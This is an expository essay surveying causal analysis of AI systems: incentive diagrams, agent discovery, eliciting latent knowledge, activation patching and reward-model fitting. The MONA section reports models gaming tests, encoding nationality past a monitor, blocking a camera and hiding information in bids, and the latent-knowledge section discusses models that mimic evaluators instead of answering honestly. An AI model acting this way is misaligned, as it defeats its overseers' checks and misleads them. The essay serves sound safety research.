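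In both cases, someone has to decide which paths are acceptable, because the diagram doesn't show this. The result also depends on the choice of default. If the platform already shows polarising posts and the designer takes this as the default, the protected opinions are those of an angry user. Polarising posts then score 14 and calm ones 6, so the system keeps showing polarising posts. The score also depends on how a user would click on polarising posts without becoming angry, which nobody observes in this example. Estimating this requires a causal model with accurate numbers, whereas finding the path required only the graph. As with predicted clicks, the system may still change opinions as a side effect.

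### From advising to predicting

Howard and Matheson's decision-maker uses a diagram to work out what she should do. If a company launches its product without doing market research worth $3 million, it has ignored good advice, but the calculation of the research's value is still correct. Everitt and colleagues "invert the perspective" and use the diagram to predict what a machine learning system will do, so their prediction is wrong if the system does something else.

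The change made a new concept necessary. A manager can reasonably ask how much she would pay a wizard, but a prediction has to depend on what the agent can do. The company's calculation gives an amount of money because the manager supplies the probabilities and payoffs. A developer often doesn't know these numbers for an AI system, so the graph tests show only whether an incentive is possible, not how much it is worth.

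A developer can use a causal diagram to analyse a system before anyone builds it. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, point out that knowing a system's incentives helps people predict its behaviour without fully understanding its internal workings. Carey and colleagues add that the analysis can cover a whole training setup instead of one trained model at a time.

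However, these predictions assume that the agent pursues the utility in the diagram and is, as Carey and colleagues put it, "smart enough" to do what helps it succeed. The definitions of a response incentive and an instrumental control incentive are stricter and refer to optimal policies. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends these models to agents that make repeated decisions with limited memory and computing power, without assuming that they form beliefs rationally. Everitt and colleagues proved their tests for a single decision by an optimal agent, so the proofs don't automatically apply to these agents.

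## When does an incentive diagram describe a trained system?

To test a diagram for incentives, an analyst must first choose its variables, the arrows between them, and which nodes represent the decision and the utility. To predict behaviour, she must also assume that the policy is optimal. The invented recommender came with all of this specified, but she can't determine any of it by inspecting a trained language model. The decision could be each token, each reply or a whole conversation. The utility could be the training objective, but developers usually train these models in several stages with different objectives, and the finished model may not pursue any of them. Training also rarely produces the best possible policy.

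### One system, several diagrams

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how much depends on these choices. Its example is the *actor-critic* design from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. An actor chooses the actions, and a critic predicts how much reward each one will bring. If the recommender works this way, the critic learns that polarising posts get more clicks than calm ones, and the actor learns to choose them, which makes users angry.

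An analyst might treat the critic as the only agent, with accurate predictions as its utility, and the actor as an ordinary variable. In that diagram, neither the user's opinions nor the clicks lie on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the diagram shows no incentive to influence them. The critic affects them only because the actor adapts to it during training, and the diagram has no arrow for this adaptation. If the analyst merges the two parts into one agent that chooses posts to get clicks, the path from posts through opinions to clicks reappears, and so does the incentive.

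Kenton and colleagues, who credit Paul Christiano with raising the problem in 2019, accept the merged diagram as accurate. They also accept a more detailed diagram with two agents, but the incentive definitions cover only one agent.

### Finding the agent by experiment

*Discovering Agents* proposes an experimental way to find the decision and utility nodes. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

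To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a *mechanism*, a second variable that sets how the first depends on its causes. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

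The first algorithm changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow from the changed mechanism to any that responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of that position. The mouse then stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. In a further check, the mouse stops adapting altogether when its choice has no effects. The second algorithm uses these results to label the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its utility.

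Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the true diagram, including the decision and the utility, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that agents choose optimally after every intervention and that the experimenter can make each variable any function of its causes. It also assumes that different agents have different utilities. If a person and a robot assistant share a utility, the algorithms label them as a single agent.

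The analyst still has to choose the variables, and the labels depend on that choice. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct:

| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
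| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

For neural networks, the main obstacle is the amount of computation the experiments require. The mouse can learn about new ice from repeated trials, but a network with fixed parameters usually can't. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the RL training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. To apply their algorithms, an experimenter would have to retrain the network under each changed mechanism, which is feasible in a small simulation but would take far too much computation for a large language model. The experimenter could instead describe the change in the model's prompt, but the model might respond differently to a description than to training in the changed environment.

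Kenton and colleagues also used the algorithms as a thought experiment, applying them to the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. They found that the original diagram doesn't show whether the click model's predictions depend on how people react to posts, which is the case where the proposal can fail. They conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than an agent's decision rule responds to another mechanism. Everitt co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced the tests, so the correction comes from within the same research programme.

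### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used a causal influence diagram to predict the effect of a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), and then ran experiments. The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its developers would not want. Ordinary RL encourages this because it trains each action on all the rewards that follow. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and an approval score. An overseer sets the score by judging how useful the action looks for the future, without seeing its actual consequences.

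Let aᵢ be an action, sᵢ the state it produces and rⱼ any later reward. The diagram for ordinary RL contains the path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

According to their theorem, an ordinary RL agent has an instrumental control incentive on every state and reward from sᵢ onwards. A MONA agent has this incentive only on sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval, because later rewards don't count towards the utility of aᵢ. As with the other graphical tests, the theorem shows only that these incentives are possible.

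In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer", because it otherwise did too well on these problems to have room to improve. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers trained ten models with ordinary RL and ten with MONA. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its code passed them but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the held-back ones.

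The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. Cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor for references to nationality gave it almost no penalty. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary RL model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

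In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid got a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. This result is less surprising than the others, because the researchers calculated the approval score from a policy that already behaved well. When they added noise to the score, the agent had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task well.

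These experiments test the training method and the assumption that real training comes close enough to an optimal policy for the incentives to matter. They don't test the theorem, which is proved from the diagrams. In a variation on the loan experiment, a separate frozen model made the decision, and its score was used as the approval for the rewritten application. The model being trained used nationality again, even though training still optimized each action over only one step. This fits the theory, because the approval now depended on an outcome that the rewritten text could influence.

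An auction experiment fits less well. Two models bid against each other repeatedly, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information in their bids, and earned more when they did. But they eventually settled on competitive bidding, as they also did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the complicated training setup, which is plausible. Still, the result shows that a possible incentive does not reliably predict what a system will learn.

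Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A MONA agent might accidentally take the first step of a reward hack because that step also looks good to the overseer, or it might keep a tendency from earlier training. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because it may prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

### What must a capable agent have learned?

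The analyses so far take the environment's causal structure as given and derive what an agent would do in it. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt instead proved that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned that structure. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) builds on their theorem and calls an agent *robustly capable* if it chooses an optimal policy for every shift in the environment, such as a hotter climate or a jammed wind gauge. As an agent approaches this standard, its model approaches the true causal model, with an error at most proportional to the utility the agent loses by acting suboptimally.

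An agent's choices can reveal its model. Suppose an agent gets one point for correctly forecasting rain or dry weather. We tell it that we will make it rain with probability r and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the agent should forecast rain once r + (1 − r)p exceeds one half. If it switches from forecasting dry weather to forecasting rain at r = 0.2, it is acting as if p were 37.5%. An agent that switches at the best point for every such intervention must have the right probabilities, at least implicitly.

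The theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single utility, under two further conditions. The best policy must change when the environment's probabilities change, as it does in the forecasting example. The decision must also affect utility only directly, not through anything else in the environment. This rules out the recommender, whose posts affect clicks through the user's opinions. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan partly extended the result to such cases in 2025. *General Agents Contain World Models*, a 2025 paper by Richens, Everitt and two others, reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals.

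These results are limited evidence about today's models, because no language model is close to optimal under every possible shift, and a network with frozen parameters may be unable to detect a shift. The theorem also doesn't show where in a network the causal model is, or whether anyone could find it.

It also requires knowing the utility. If correct forecasts of rain earned two points instead of one, the same switch at r = 0.2 would imply that the natural chance of rain is about 17%.

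### Can training guarantee honest answers?

Friedl and colleagues examine what happens if training leaves the utility uncertain. They study *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed this problem in 2021. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if the system considers it the most probable.

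In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer's verdicts determine its reward. If the engineer is right about every piece of code used in training, a model that reports its own best judgment and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict will give the same answers during training. They will differ later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call the model that predicts the engineer's verdict an *evaluation simulator*.

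Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes mistakes only outside the training distributions. If the training strategy is "indifferent" between agents that are robustly capable on those distributions, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two utilities, one that rewards being right and one that rewards agreeing with the evaluator. Both have the same optimal policies throughout training, so an analyst can't determine from behaviour in training which one to put in the diagram.

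The argument depends mostly on the word "indifferent", which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training may produce either agent. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption. Real training may well favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and singular learning theory is an attempt to describe this kind of bias. The bias could favour either the honest model or the simulator, so a developer would need evidence about it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that honest models are impossible or even unlikely.

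The result also does not rule out methods that look inside the network. If developers could reliably read a model's beliefs from its internal values, they could reward honesty directly, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this. But they assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If a model has concepts that people lack, it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

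A companion theorem doesn't assume indifference. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest, because repeating those mistakes earns more reward than correcting them. This may be the more practical warning, since human evaluators make predictable mistakes. But it depends on the conditions of the 2024 theorem, which Friedl and colleagues use to show that the agent knows its answer is wrong.

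## What does swapping a network's internal activations reveal about cause?

Developers who want to reward a model for reporting its beliefs honestly first need to find the activations that hold those beliefs and affect its answers. Researchers usually test an activation by overwriting it while the network runs and checking whether the output changes. This test applies mediation analysis, a method for answering Robins and Greenland's question of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, or *mediator*.

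Suppose that 800 of 1,000 untreated patients have high blood pressure, and that a drug would reduce this number to 300. An untreated patient's risk of a heart attack is 15% with high blood pressure and 5% with normal blood pressure. The drug also protects the heart directly, but only in patients with high blood pressure, whose risk falls to 10%. The number of heart attacks then depends on both the drug and the blood pressure:

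| | Blood pressure as it would be without the drug | Blood pressure as it would be with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 130 | 80 |
| Drug | 90 | 65 |

The *total effect* of the drug is to prevent 65 heart attacks, since the number falls from 130 to 65. The *natural direct effect* is what the drug would do if each patient's blood pressure stayed where it would have been without it, which is to prevent 40. The *natural indirect effect* is what would happen if nobody took the drug but each patient had the blood pressure that the drug would have given them, which is to prevent 50. If Y(x, m) is the outcome under treatment x with the mediator at m, and M(x) is the value that the mediator takes under treatment x, then

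total effect = E[ Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]

natural direct effect = E[ Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]

natural indirect effect = E[ Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) ]

These definitions come from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 conference paper that went online in 2013. The direct and indirect effects add up to 90 prevented heart attacks instead of 65 because the two benefits overlap. A patient whose blood pressure has become normal gains nothing from the direct protection. The overlap also makes the indirect effect depend on the starting point. Among patients who take the drug, its effect on blood pressure prevents only 25 heart attacks instead of 50. Robins and Greenland called the 50 a *pure* indirect effect and the 25 a *total* indirect effect. The difference between them is the *interaction*, which is zero in a linear model.

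A clinical trial can measure only two of the four numbers in the table, the 130 and the 65. The other two are for patients who get one treatment but have the blood pressure they would have had under the other. As Robins and Greenland pointed out, measuring these would require testing the same patients with and without the drug, which is rarely possible. Setting every patient's blood pressure at random wouldn't be enough either, because it would show the risk at each level but not which patients would have had that level naturally.

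Epidemiologists therefore have to assume that, among patients with the same measured characteristics, a patient's risk at a given treatment and blood pressure is unrelated to the blood pressure that patient would have had under the other treatment. The assumption fails if, for example, the patients whose blood pressure responds to the drug also have stronger hearts. Pearl shows how to read this kind of independence from a causal graph, but no experiment can check it directly, because it concerns two situations that can't both happen to the same person.

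### Rerunning the same input

Researchers can record every value a neural network computes, set any of them, and run the same input as often as they like. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that this avoids what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, that nobody can observe one patient under two treatments at once. For a network, a researcher can compute all four numbers in the table.

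Researchers also know how to swap activations in practice. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if someone can explain how to carry out the intervention it involves. A doctor has no obvious way to give a patient the blood pressure they would have had on a drug they never took, but a program can easily copy an activation from one run into another.

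Researchers call this copying *activation patching*. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe a browser tool that lets non-experts try it, and explain the method with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save its *activations*, the values it computes at each layer for each token.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
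3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. The later layers then continue from the new value.
4. Check the output. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

In the terms of mediation analysis, the prompt is the treatment and the activation is the mediator. The experiment measures Pearl's natural indirect effect, because the prompt stays the same while the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other prompt. Researchers repeat the experiment across layers, tokens and many pairs of prompts. They also patch smaller parts of the network, such as single neurons or attention heads.

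### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, looking for the parts of the language model GPT-2 that produce gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here about 93.

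To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it has when "man" replaces "nurse". They built 2,873 sentences by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained copy with random parameters, so the bias came from training. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word embeddings, where the model first represents each word, and in the layer after them.

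To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). The intervention changed "she" to "he". Patching just 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. The individual heads' effects added up to within about 11% of the effect of patching them all together, and the researchers concluded that the heads work mostly independently.

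Ten heads can match the effect of all 144 partly because many of the others reduce it, so the result doesn't mean the others do nothing. Replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the profession as well as changing the likely gender, so a neuron that carries information about professions could get a high score too.

### When two components can each do the job

The effects of individual components don't always add up to the total effect, even approximately. Suppose a network answers correctly if at least one of two heads has the value it gets from the right prompt. Starting from a wrong prompt, restoring either head alone recovers the whole effect, so the two effects add up to twice the total. Starting from the right prompt, removing either head alone changes nothing because the other still works. If the network needs both heads, restoring either alone does nothing, and removing either alone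 eliminates the whole effect.

| | Either head is sufficient | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| Restore A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Restore B alone | 1 | 0 |
| Remove A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B alone | 0 | 1 |

Removing components one at a time misses pairs that back each other up, and restoring them one at a time misses pairs that only work together. Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda described these in 2024 as OR and AND circuits, respectively. The Shapley value would give each head 1/2 in both cases, which adds up to the correct total but doesn't show which kind of circuit the heads form.

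Pearl had already given a medical example that works like the AND case. A patient takes aspirin only if he also gets a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug cures him, but its natural direct effect is zero, because that effect is calculated with his aspirin held at the level he would take without the drug, which is none. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the natural indirect effect is also zero, and the cure is due entirely to the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

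### The interaction inside the patching score

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (June 2026), Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues worked out how much this matters in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a running state for each token, called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its output to that state. Information from earlier layers can therefore always bypass the component that a researcher patches.

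Let a be the normal prompt and a′ the altered one, usually called the *clean* and *corrupted* prompts. A component can then get two scores:

removal score = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

restoration score = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the removal score equals the restoration score plus the interaction

Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

In the drug example, counting prevented heart attacks, the removal score is 25, the restoration score is 50, and the interaction is −25.

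The paper says that activation patching measures the natural indirect effect and that this effect contains a hidden interaction. It uses that name for the removal score, following a later convention in epidemiology, but Pearl's natural indirect effect, which Vig and colleagues used, is the restoration score. The interaction is therefore a problem for the many recent studies that rank components by removing them and treat the score as the component's own contribution. It isn't an error in Pearl's definition, although a restoration score leaves out whatever a component does only in combination with others.

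The size of the interaction depends on three things, as this formula shows:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, and δ_B is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component. H̄ is an averaged Hessian, which measures how the model's output curves as the residual stream changes. If the two prompts are very similar, both movements are small and so is the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues think this is why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction when they changed only "she" to "he".

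Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the idea on a well-known task in which GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this ability to a *circuit* of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others, the "name movers", copy the remaining name to the output. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with corrupted versions in which no name appears twice, and measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one.

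| Head | Role | Restoration score | Interaction | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |

The two name movers rank first and second among the model's 144 heads by restoration score, but 12th and 142nd by removal score, so a researcher who kept only the heads with the highest removal scores could easily discard the second one. Restoration scores, in turn, understate the heads that detect the repeated name. Restoring one of them has almost no effect because the heads it works with are still processing a prompt without a repeated name.

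The two rankings agreed almost perfectly when the model had to choose between singular and plural verbs, with a rank correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.60 for gender bias and 0.51 for the task with the names. In the next larger version of GPT-2, the correlation for the names task fell to 0.15.

A head's interaction score doesn't identify which other heads it interacts with. Wang and colleagues had found backup heads that resemble the name movers. Four of these have negative interactions, as expected of a backup, but removing the name movers barely changed the effect of three of them. Other backup heads did respond, including one whose removal score rose from 0.05 in the intact model to 0.31 once the name movers were gone.

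Removing all 144 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3.68, but removing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it more, by 4.75. The other 118 heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is removed. Researchers often test a circuit by removing everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives, but that test can't show what the outside heads do without the circuit.

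Most of this detailed evidence comes from one small model, on a task that researchers had already studied by removing groups of heads. Without that earlier work, the interaction scores would have been hard to interpret. Nobody can test every group of heads in a large model, since even 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups. Artificial benchmarks may also make patching look too reliable. Researchers often test their methods on transformers compiled from hand-written programs, and the interaction was essentially zero in 99 of the 129 such programs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked.

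### Choosing the inputs and the variables

A patched network contains values from two different prompts, and these may never occur together in a normal run. The later layers then have to process a combination unlike any that occurred in training. SHAP has a similar problem when it combines feature values that never occur together. The output after a patch shows what the network can do, but it may have little to do with how the network usually produces its answer.

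The choice of corrupted prompt also changes which components seem important. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of using a prompt without a repeated name, all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help detect the repetition, dropped out of the top 26 by removal score. With the other corrupted prompts, one of them had ranked second. A swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so comparing it with the original shows little about how the model detects repetition. Both rankings can be correct, because the corrupted prompt is part of the *estimand*, the quantity the researcher is estimating. In medicine, a drug's effect likewise depends on whether the trial compares it with a placebo or with another drug.

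Besides patching whole heads or neurons, researchers can change an activation along a single direction or within a *subspace*, a set of several directions. In work presented at a 2024 conference, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that this can produce an illusion. A tiny network with three internal units shows why. For an input x, units 1 and 3 both equal x and unit 2 is always zero. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so it equals x, and unit 1 has no effect.

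Suppose the input is 1, which gives the units the values (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in the information from an input of 5 along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The sum of those two units must rise from 1 to 5, so each goes up by 2. The units are now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The patch has transferred the whole effect, even though the answer passes only through unit 3 in normal runs. It did this by using the difference in unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally inactive. The result could therefore mislead a researcher into thinking that the network stores its answer along this direction.

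Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov's definition would also classify some good explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Even so, a successful patch is compatible with more than one account of how the network works, and researchers need further experiments to choose between them.

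A related method, *causal abstraction*, tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher looks for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then checks whether swapping values in the network has the same result as swapping the matching variables in the algorithm. Most studies use linear maps. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm. On the task with the names, they found maps that gave a 100% match even for language models with random parameters, which can't do the task.

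Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables can carry out the algorithm itself, so a match between the two is informative only if the researcher limits how complicated the map can be. Any such limit is an assumption about how networks represent information. Requiring a linear map is reasonable, but the requirement doesn't come from the theory of causal abstraction.

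### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a network stores a piece of knowledge, it should help researchers change that knowledge. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a version of patching called *causal tracing*. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to its representation of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and restored one activation at a time. Restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's last token often brought the answer back. They then edited the weights in one of those layers to make the model give a new answer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the fact.

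Peter Hase and colleagues tested this conclusion in 2023. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing gives the strongest result for that fact. Hase and colleagues found no such relationship when they replaced a fact with a new one. Edits often succeeded in layers with weak tracing results, and the tracing results did not help in choosing the best layer. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. For one of these, the tracing results had some predictive value, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

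The tracing measurements could still be right. Tracing estimates how much an activation matters while the model processes a particular prompt, whereas an edit permanently changes weights and can work by overriding a fact that the model retrieves elsewhere. Likewise, even if a drug prevents heart attacks mainly by lowering blood pressure, lowering blood pressure may not be the best way to prevent them. A developer who hopes to remove dangerous knowledge from a model has to test the edit itself, because tracing may not have found the right place to intervene.

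### Stating and testing causal claims

Epidemiologists need assumptions to estimate an indirect effect from their data. Interpretability researchers can compute the effect directly in a network, but they still need assumptions to infer the mechanism from it. *Position* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) argues that they rarely state these assumptions, and lists three for activation patching: the components in question must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the measure of behaviour must capture the property of interest. Makelov's illusion violates the second assumption.

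Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on its *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the evidence supports the causal claim. Six discussed these assumptions partially, and four not at all. Five treated a good score on a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions. Three did this partly, and only two clearly distinguished the score from the assumptions.

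In a second audit, two people classified each of 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section on assumptions. Lin and Liu judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

The audits are weaker evidence than these counts suggest. In the larger one, the two people saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as title and venue. An abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions, so the finding of zero out of 30 means little. The two people agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how fully each disclosed its assumptions. A single person classified the original ten papers, and the sample wasn't random. Lin and Liu also describe Wang and colleagues' study as patching 10 attention heads, although its circuit contains 26. The audits do support the modest claim that the field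 has no established habit of stating assumptions, at least where readers would easily see them.

Lin and Liu want authors who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, explain what supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and describe how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They accept that this could turn into a formality, but the practice would still have helped in several of the cases above. For example, if a paper had stated that its removal scores assumed no backup heads, readers would have had an obvious experiment to ask for.

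Another problem is statistical. Researchers often look at their results as they come in, test more of the cases that seem interesting, and stop once the pattern looks clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if they fix the number of tests beforehand. In July 2026, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposed intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks them. The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and gives each test a score between 0 and 1. After n tests, the simplest version of the interval extends on either side of the average score by

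√( log(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

and δ is the acceptable chance of error, such as 0.05. With 2,000 tests, this gives a margin of 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval that allows only one look at the data. A more sophisticated method, which takes advantage of scores that vary little, reduced the margin to about 0.005 in Asiaee's GPT-2 experiments.

Those experiments used the task with the names and scored each patch by how much of the normal behaviour it recovered:

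recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97% on average. The sophisticated method needed 102 tests to certify that the true average was at least 90%, while the simple one needed 1,875.

Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, swapping some of their internal values between images and comparing the results with those of the same swaps in the original network. One simplified version matched the original 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time at 50%. A faithfulness score for an explanation therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how severe the interventions were.

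Asiaee states that the method makes estimates more reliable but doesn't establish that an explanation captures the right causal structure. In GPT-2, for example, restoring only three name-mover heads recovered 96% of the normal behaviour, nearly as much as restoring all 13, and the method could certify that the true figure was at least 95%. But this restoration experiment shows only that the three heads are sufficient for these prompts. Other heads might be sufficient too. To find out whether the network needs these three, a researcher would have to remove them, along with any backups.

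## Why are reward models fitted with a formula for paired comparisons?

Developers often find out which answers people want by showing them two and asking which is better, since people tend to find this easier than scoring each one. But reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. Psychologists also had to turn comparisons into numbers in the 1920s, when they wanted to put sensations on a scale.

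### Thurstone's noisy impressions

Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample or, as he recalls in *The Measurement of Value*, the seriousness of a crime. He started from the fact that someone who judges the same two samples many times will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) proposed that each look at a sample produces an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression. How often one sample is preferred then shows how far apart the two typical values are.

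In the simplest version, all impressions vary independently and by the same amount, and that amount is the unit of the scale. A sample that beats its rival 76% of the time is then one unit above it, and one that wins 92% of the time is two units above.

Thurstone defined the scale for a single judge as the spacing that makes her impressions follow a bell curve, so the curve was not an assumption. For a group of judges, he admitted that it was an assumption, and thought it safe if the group was "not split in some curious way". When impressions of some samples vary more than those of others, equal win rates can correspond to unequal distances on the scale. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, impressions of sample B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, but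 C is 1.5 times as far from B as B is from A.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that he came to the subject through taste tests, where people judge more easily if they try only a few items at a time. He and Terry gave each item a positive worth u, with

P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

If r is the logarithm of the worth, this becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

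Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Bradley illustrates the method with a taste test of four versions of a product. From 372 comparisons, he estimates worths of 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Nobody compared the third version with the fourth, but tasters compared each of them with the first two, so the formula can predict that the third would beat the fourth 62% of the time. If the items fell into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data would not show how the groups' scores relate.

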